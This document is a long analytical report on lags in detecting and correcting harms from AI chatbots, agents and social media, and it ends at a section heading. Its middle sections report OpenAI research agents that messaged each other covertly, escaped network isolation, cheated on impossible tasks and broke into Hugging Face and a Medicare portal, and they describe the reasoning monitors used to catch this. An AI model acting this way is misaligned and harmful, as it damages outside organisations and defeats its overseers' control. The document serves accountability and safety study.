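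Their disagreement is partly about rare failures, which a small trial can miss, as in the sleep headband example. If a model fails badly in one session out of 100,000, employees who run 10,000 sessions have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. About 300,000 monitored sessions would raise that chance to 95 per cent, and a developer could reach that number by adding users in steps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

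OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators connected an alert on their own network to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had broken in during a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The first signs had appeared in training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but on 12 May an agent left a message for others in a shared software store, and by 26 May one had reached the internet. An internal team saw both behaviours in late May, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know how significant they were.

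On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents' messages. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared store. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed exposed passwords and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The behaviour returned after a repair that removed one cause, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

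METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

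Some agents wrote that the attack was wrong and stayed out of it, while others wrote that it was outside their task but joined anyway. The agents that joined ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's decisive alert came three days later. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

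The detection lag was short, as someone at OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour within days of their first reaching the internet. The response lag was seven to eight weeks, from late May until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. Better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. When the company later ran the latest version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the staff on duty had let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

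OpenAI also found that agents had received rewards during training after cheating in similar ways. The GPT-4o update had the same weakness. In both cases the company rewarded what it could measure, which was users' approval for GPT-4o and a passing result for the agents. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat such measurements more critically, but that promise concerned product launches, and the agents' cheating developed in research.

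### What outsiders could check

Within days of the disclosure, other AI executives were demanding an explanation (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after admitting its involvement, and METR's findings appeared the same day.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts and twice invited them back with more data after they raised questions, but it limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation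 and repairs. The inquiry therefore provides good evidence about how the agents behaved, but none about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR wrote that it had mentioned every important removal. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB's crash investigators.

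The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch considers it lucky that the public learned of the incident, since OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it once Hugging Face had done so. OpenAI might have found the attack anyway by following the alert on its own network, but it is less certain that the public would then have heard of it.

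Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the three dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with the evaluator METR, which Korbak considered part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if staff believe that being frank with an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors, published in November, include a section on discussions with employees.

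### The breach of a Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice its intruder. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records.

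*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out a timeline from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later. They were working on repairs by 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

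Detection took at most 54 days. At least 33 more days passed before repairs began, and for 29 of them OpenAI had not told the agency. A company that has just reviewed billions of runs may need time to confirm its findings, but anyone else who discovered the flaw during the delay could have exploited it.

Anthony Albanese made the breach public in September and criticised OpenAI's response, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

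### Two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company spent the time strengthening its research systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. It also moved staff to safety work. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

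Another escape soon tested these changes. On 20 September a research agent got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI blocked the route, abandoned that training run and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It later cut off internet access for frontier training altogether, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

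OpenAI responded far faster in September than in the summer, when it took seven to eight weeks to stop the agents. This is fairly good evidence that the company learned from the earlier incident. However, the September agent got out even though its training already penalised such behaviour, so the company had not learned to prevent escapes.

These incidents support the labs' claim only in part. OpenAI learned a great deal from them and the damage was limited, but none of the lessons came from a public release. The agents were still in research or testing, and the organisations they attacked had not agreed to take part. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. If that is right, a lab that relies on learning from mild failures may have few left to learn from.

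### Chatbots and vulnerable people

When an agent contacts a forbidden server, it leaves a record that software can flag, but a conversation that harms someone may look to the company like ordinary heavy use.

Reports of such harm began within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new safeguards at once, but did not bar under-18s from open-ended chats until November 2025.

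In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. He died nearly two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so withdrawing it could not have corrected any fault in ChatGPT's responses to him.

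OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's answers to questions about suicide before its launches. On the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A year later, its long-running agent similarly became worse at following instructions the longer it worked, and short tests had missed both problems. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it admitted in May 2025 that it did not yet use their work in launch decisions.

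OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in late September 2025. In October it said that it had retrained ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. This improvement was in ChatGPT's answers, which are much easier to measure than whether fewer users came to harm. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

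Causation is as hard to establish here as it was for social media. If those 800 million people had the same suicide rate as the world's population, about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A list of deaths among users therefore cannot show whether the chatbot raises the risk. Transcripts are better evidence of a faulty product because they record what the chatbot wrote to someone in danger, but they cannot show what the person would have done without it.

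State governments have sued OpenAI without waiting for population studies. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It announced further protections for teenagers on 30 October, according to its *Safety* page. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which it alleges OpenAI should have foreseen, according to *California sues OpenAI* in the Los Angeles Times.

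### Looking for harms in public posts

Users often describe a problem online long before anyone investigates it. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented a way to find such accounts automatically. They had a language model read 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI, and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions.

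User frustration was the largest category, with 45 per cent of the posts, and much of it was routine complaints about a product. Another 14 per cent described psychological distress. Posts about agents that acted without permission rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted all the files in their home directory.

About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion, and posting peaked when companies changed their chatbots. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it for good in February 2026. Replacing GPT-4o, which flattered people, distressed some users who had grown attached to it. OpenAI's engineers could swap models in a day, but users had come to rely on GPT-4o within 15 months of its launch, so Collingridge's dilemma can evidently set in that quickly.

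Rowe and colleagues checked their filter on 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected. Their results imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts described harm from AI. They report that the filter finds 97 per cent of relevant posts, but this figure weights the two groups equally. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber selected ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of all rejected posts described harm, the filter missed roughly 100,000 posts and found closer to 80 per cent of the relevant ones. This estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true share could be well above or below that.

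They also conclude that the method can cut detection time from months to days, because the grief appeared in the posts within days of each change. That is promising, but the date OpenAI retired GPT-4o was already known, and the categories were created after the events, from all 18 months of posts. A harder test would be to run the system continuously and see whether it flags a harm that nobody expects.

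Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and someone in a severe crisis may not post at all. People harmed by someone else's AI may not know that AI was involved. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system for its user. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. That customer might never have learned why they lost their place.

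### Incidents that nobody counts

Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps. According to Rowe and colleagues, the OECD's monitor, which draws on news reports, lists more than 17,000 incidents, while the AI Incident Database lists about 1,600. This tenfold difference suggests that the counts depend more on how each database collects incidents than on how often AI fails. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but it defines these narrowly and keeps the reports confidential.

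Victims cannot be relied on to report incidents missing from the records, because they may not notice them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems, 北京商报 reported. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Services Australia had not noticed its intruder either, and it too learned of the breach only because a developer searched its own records and chose to disclose what it found.

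Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents two independent searches both missed by comparing their results. Suppose developers find 20 incidents in their logs, victims report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The developers found 4 of the victims' 10, or 40 per cent. If they found the same share of all incidents, there were about 50, of which 24 appear on neither list. The method works only if both sides disclose every incident they found and neither search influences the other. Developers publish only the incidents they select, so nobody can make this calculation for AI.

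### How the lags compare

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal | ChatGPT and suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 24 April 2025 | 26 May 2026: first internet access | 19 June 2026 | November 2022 |
| First credible warning | 27 April 2025 | Late May 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | March 2023, or August 2025 if only ChatGPT cases count |
| Acknowledgement | 27 April 2025 | 5 July 2026, in part | 11 September 2026 | August 2025 |
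| Correction | 28 to 29 April 2025: old version restored | 19 July 2026: tests stopped | Mid-September 2026: repairs | September to October 2025: parental controls and retraining |
| Response lag | Up to 2 days | 7 to 8 weeks | At least 33 days | 5 weeks to 2.5 years |
| Verified correction | August 2025, by OpenAI's own test | September 2026, for faster detection only | None published | None for users' health |

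OpenAI's systems recorded what its agents did, so the company could detect their misbehaviour within minutes when its monitors were running. Finding the Medicare breach still took up to eight weeks because nobody had looked. The flattery affected users, but it was obvious in single answers, so OpenAI recognised it within days. Warnings about harm that builds up over months of private conversation took far longer to reach the company, and the main safeguards came nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch.

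Developers could shorten this longer lag. OpenAI already gives new versions of ChatGPT to small groups and compares how well users like them. It could similarly introduce safeguards to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, and ask willing users about their sleep, mood and time spent with other people. No one would wait longer for a safeguard than in an ordinary gradual launch, and the company would learn whether its corrections help the people they are meant for.

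## Company documents and court evidence on social media

The results of the first large public experiment on Facebook came out in January 2019, but the company had been studying its users privately for years. Employees' slides, emails and chat messages show what they knew and when. Employees leaked some of this material, but much more became public because courts made the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, hand it over. The response lag starts at the first sound internal evidence, so a single document that reveals earlier evidence can add years to it.

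Employees wrote these documents for colleagues, usually before anyone had sued, so they had little reason to exaggerate the company's faults. The main weakness of this evidence is that someone selected it. A leaker copies the documents she can reach and thinks important, and a lawyer picks a few pages out of millions to persuade a jury. A damning line may also be one employee's opinion that others later showed to be wrong.

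The most quoted line, from a 2019 slide, was that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook later pointed out that this was a third of the girls who already had body image problems. If 40 per cent of girls had such problems, the share of all teenage girls would be about one in eight, which is still a lot of girls but well under half the quoted figure.

Context can also make a document look worse. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes as an exhibit a June 2019 report which found that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. That figure means little without the rate at which Instagram recommended minors to adults in general, which an exhibit in a separate federal trial in 2025 put at about 7 per cent.

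Trial exhibits are better evidence than leaks because the company can respond with its own documents. The New Mexico judge relied on an exhibit that Meta had introduced in finding that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar were online before 2014, when foreign telephone companies entered the market and the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to about $1.50. Many new phones came with Facebook preinstalled. The number of users grew from a couple of million to roughly 18 million by 2018, about a third of the population.

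Hostile posts about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority to whom Myanmar mostly denies citizenship, were circulating by then. On 1 June 2012 a spokesman for the president claimed on Facebook that Rohingya terrorists were crossing the border. A week later, serious violence broke out between Buddhists and Muslims in the western state of Rakhine.

Reuters described early warnings to Facebook about Myanmar in a 2018 investigation. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist on a Stanford fellowship, met a Facebook vice-president to discuss hate speech in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In May 2015 David Madden, the founder of a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

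Facebook did little in response. After the Mandalay riots, a company official promised to translate its rules into Burmese, but this took until September 2015. Early that year, only two of its content reviewers spoke Burmese. Facebook's translation tool couldn't make up for the shortage. Reuters found that it had rendered a post urging people to kill every Muslim they saw as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company nevertheless kept expanding, and in June 2016 it introduced a service that let people in Myanmar use Facebook without paying for data.

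On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Rakhine, Myanmar, and the army responded with mass killings, rape and the burning of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. In August 2018 they described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and called its response "slow and ineffective". They said the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed to be examined independently, and regretted that Facebook could not supply data for Myanmar.

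The case against Facebook is stronger on negligence than on causation. Myanmar's army had its own plans, weapons and propaganda, and violence against the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed. But the company had received specific warnings from credible people, and it could have hired Burmese speakers at little cost. It could have done this without withdrawing from a country where many people were getting uncensored news for the first time.

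### What changed in Myanmar, and a test of it

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate in April 2018 that the company needed to do more in Myanmar. On 27 August, the day the UN investigators published their findings, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, including those of the army's commander. In November it released a human rights assessment it had commissioned, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

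By then Facebook had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It also reported that, of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, its software had found 63 per cent before any user complained, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. This is a poor measure of success because it leaves out the hate speech Facebook missed. If users published 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 10,000, of which its software had found 6,300 first, the rate would be 63 per cent even though 90,000 posts remained.

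In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's checks more directly by submitting eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, most of it taken from the UN investigators' report. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. The sample is small, but if Facebook's checks had caught even half of such advertisements, the chance of all eight getting through would have been 1 in 256. Four years after its admission, the company had not fixed the problem for advertisements, which it reviews before publication.

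### What Instagram's researchers found

Instagram opened in October 2010, and Facebook bought it in 2012. By 2018, according to witnesses in New Mexico, an internal report described autoplay, endless scrolling and trivial notifications as "addictive-like". Surveys on body image followed in 2019 and 2020. In one, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. A May 2020 presentation, which drew on nearly 80 studies of the company's own products, described teenagers as drawn to novelty and reward but lacking the judgement to limit themselves. It also stated that fewer notifications would reduce time spent on the app.

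Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a Meta experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed because participants' existing beliefs about Facebook could have influenced their answers. The published deactivation experiments have the same weakness, so the objection is reasonable, but it is a reason to design a better study.

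None of this was public until September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on tens of thousands of pages that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving Facebook. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October. Two senators had asked Facebook in August for its research on children's mental health, but the company had not handed over the studies.

Facebook replied that the newspaper had cherry-picked its findings. Its surveys had asked teenagers about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. On 11 of them, more of the girls who were struggling with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The exception was body image. Facebook also argued that it had done the research to improve its products, and that critics were punishing it for doing so.

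Both sides relied on what teenagers thought had caused their feelings, which is weak evidence of harm or benefit. The surveys were still good enough as a warning, because they identified a specific problem in a specific group, and the company could have tested changes immediately.

Instagram could act quickly when it wanted to. In January 2019 the father of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had killed herself in 2017, publicly blamed Instagram, and within about two weeks the company banned graphic images of self-harm. Few users or advertisers wanted that content, and the company took much longer to change features that kept teenagers on the app. In 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way".

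### Teen Accounts and other safety tools

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. They make under-18s' profiles private by default, restrict who can message them, filter sensitive content and mute notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. By April 2025 Meta had 54 million active Teen Accounts, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

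The fullest independent test appeared a year after the launch. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and researchers at New York University and Northeastern University, along with several child safety groups, tried 47 of Instagram's safety tools on test accounts. They judged that 8 worked as described, 9 worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. In one case, they got round a blocked search by typing two of its words without a space. Meta replied that the report misrepresented how the tools worked, and that teenagers with the new accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact.

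The testers were not neutral. Béjar later testified for New Mexico against Meta, and some of the groups represent bereaved parents. Counting discontinued tools as failures also overstates how many current tools fail. Still, outsiders can repeat such tests but cannot check Meta's claim about what teenagers see.

In 2024 the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar set up a private network of fake Instagram profiles, some listed as 13 years old, and shared 85 pieces of self-harm content over a month. Instagram removed none of it, although Meta says that, of the self-harm content it removes, its software finds about 99 per cent before anyone reports it. Meta's researchers found in 2023 and 2024 that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw about three times as much content dwelling on body shape and dieting as other teenagers did. Reuters reported that Meta's existing filters missed nearly all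 of the sensitive material in that study.

These tests show whether a tool works, but not whether teenagers are better off. The little evidence on that question is discouraging. When Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, employees reported no change in overall wellbeing. A complaint that Kentucky's lawyers had redacted badly revealed in 2024 that TikTok had tested a prompt for teenagers who reached 60 minutes of use a day. Their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok said the complaint quoted its documents out of context.

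### The trials of 2026

Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, and thousands of families and school districts have brought their own cases. The first verdicts came in March 2026. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) lists most of the results up to the end of October.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Result | Latest reported position |
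|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico, jury | $375 million for 75,000 breaches of consumer law | Meta to appeal |
| 25 March | K.G.M., a woman of 20, Los Angeles jury | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Meta appealed in July; YouTube planned to |
| 6 August | New Mexico, judge | $567 million for treatment and prevention, plus limits on teenagers' use | Meta to appeal |
| 26 August | 47 states, Washington, DC and three territories | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion over ten years | In force, with no admission of liability |
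| 21 October | New Mexico, over Facebook users' data | $25 billion | Meta to appeal |
| 30 October | Two teenagers, Los Angeles | Meta settled with both | Trial to continue against Snap alone |

Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), which is why many reports give a total of $18 billion. The October award concerned what Facebook had told users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026), so it has no bearing on teenagers' health.

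The New Mexico jury decided that Meta had misled young users about risks, while the Los Angeles jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta maintains teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The judge in that case refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

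Only the New Mexico judge ruled on the health of a whole population. He accepted an expert's estimate that 21 per cent of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. Three experts for Meta thought the studies did not establish causation, but he rejected their view because he considered their analysis too narrow.

The judge placed too much confidence in the estimate. It rests on a review of the medical literature and a 2023 survey, adjusted only for the other influences the survey recorded. A single survey cannot separate cause from effect. But a court has to decide on the available evidence, and New Mexico law requires only that a cause contribute significantly to a harm.

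The settlement requires Meta to restrict how most American teenagers use Facebook and Instagram by late February 2027. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, Meta must limit them to two hours a day across both apps, block access from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide the number of likes. Time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes does not count towards the limit. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, the limit will fall to an hour per app.

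Two of these measures resemble the ones that made no difference in the companies' own tests. A lockout that only a parent can lift is much stronger than a prompt, so it may well reduce use, though teenagers may move to other apps. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but nobody has to measure whether young people feel or sleep better. Meta (2026) announced that the agreement would establish an independent research foundation and that Meta would share consenting users' data with the foundation. PPC Land could find no such foundation in the signed documents.

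### Whether exposure discouraged research

The model by Figueroa and colleagues predicts that a company has a reason to find less when its researchers' findings hurt it. In September 2021, as Haugen's documents were coming out, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*). In an email quoted in 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he remarked that Apple did not seem to study such things.

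Meta kept studying young users after Haugen's disclosures. Court exhibits include its studies of teenagers' late-night use in August 2022 and of young people's wellbeing in June 2023. But the conditions for research seem to have changed. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who worked on virtual reality, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that after the disclosures, lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He wrote that they blocked some studies as too risky and, with rare exceptions, edited the results of every report he published. Savage (2025), another former researcher, gave a similar account.

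Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022, and that its lawyers did not edit results. Sattizahn answered that he and his fellow whistleblowers had done many of those studies, under the restrictions they described.

The number of studies a company approves doesn't show whether it avoided the awkward questions. The best independent evidence is an October 2025 ruling by a judice in Washington, DC, who found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta said that these were routine legal discussions and that it had deleted no findings. There is hardly any evidence about other companies, and any that never studied a harm would have no internal findings about it to leak.

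The New Mexico judge partly addressed this problem by ordering Meta to keep open the tools that outside researchers use to study its platforms, and by letting universities decide who may use those tools.

### Why the corrections took so long

| | Facebook in Myanmar | Teenagers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure | June 2012 | October 2010 |
| First credible warning | November 2013 | 2019, inside the company |
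| Acknowledgement | April 2018 | September 2021, for body image |
| Correction | August 2018: army accounts removed, reviewers hired | September 2024: Teen Accounts |
| Detection lag | 17 months | 8 to 9 years |
| Response lag | 4 years 9 months | About 5 years |
| Verified correction | None: Facebook failed a test in 2022 | None by late 2026 |

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In the last quarter of 2017 Facebook took in $26.76 for each user in the United States and Canada, but $2.54 for each user in Asia and the Pacific. Users in Myanmar brought in too little for their safety to get much attention, whereas Meta had a strong financial reason to keep American teenagers. The filings unsealed in 2025 allege that Instagram's staff proposed in 2019 to make all teenagers' accounts private by default, and that a growth team then estimated Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage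 users a year as a result. Instagram made private accounts the default for new users under 16 in July 2021 and for all under-18s in 2024.

Fines do not obviously outweigh that incentive. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $650 million a day. The New Mexico jury's penalty equals about 14 hours of that revenue, and the states' settlement, which is spread over ten years, equals about 26 days.

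Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, gives online services immunity for what their users post. This also weakened the pressure on Meta. Judges often dismissed lawsuits on this ground before companies had to hand over documents, so the immunity helped Meta avoid disclosing internal documents as well as paying damages. Rohingya refugees who sued Meta in California in 2021 argued that Burmese law should apply if the company claimed the immunity.

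Lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The New Mexico Department of Justice told state legislators that the state likewise "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher". In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a similar case to proceed. The threat of liability seems to have had some effect even before the verdicts, since the New Mexico judge found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the litigation.

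Section 230 immunity cannot explain the whole delay. European law gives platforms less protection, yet Instagram had the same features there, and the European Commission did not issue preliminary findings against their addictive design until July 2026. Section 230 also has benefits, because a service liable for every post might delete a lot of lawful speech to be safe.

Section 230 still limits what a successful lawsuit can change. In the New Mexico case against Meta, the judge agreed that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use by teenagers. He ordered Meta to warn users about these features but not to change them, partly because ordering changes might breach Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech, and partly because restricting only Meta would send its users to competitors.

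## Attempts to agree on embryo editing before anyone did it

Courts began to restrict Meta's products only after billions of people were using them. Biologists, by contrast, have twice tried to agree on limits to genetic engineering before it reached anyone outside a laboratory. Scientists kept to the limits agreed in the 1970s. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit asked scientists to wait for a consensus before using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but within three years a scientist in China had done so.

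### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack warned that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

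By 1973 the technique was simple enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risk they were worried about. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

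About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They chose precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work required ordinary good practice, while riskier work required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued similar guidelines.

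Researchers at the NIH then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The agency relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the work that worried Berg, so many of the restrictions were probably unnecessary. They also delayed some research. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because few places had the level of containment that the rules required. But the delay was short, and American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria in October 1982.

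This agreement had advantages that embryo editing lacks. Biologists gave up a short list of experiments for seven months, and most expected to resume them. The NIH could cut off the grants of anyone who broke its guidelines. Scientists could also test for the feared harm in mice, whereas nobody can fully test the effects of editing an embryo until the resulting child grows up.

Even so, the guidelines did not stop every breach. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the clones. The public learned of the episode only that September, from the journal *Science*.

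### Scientists deciding for everyone

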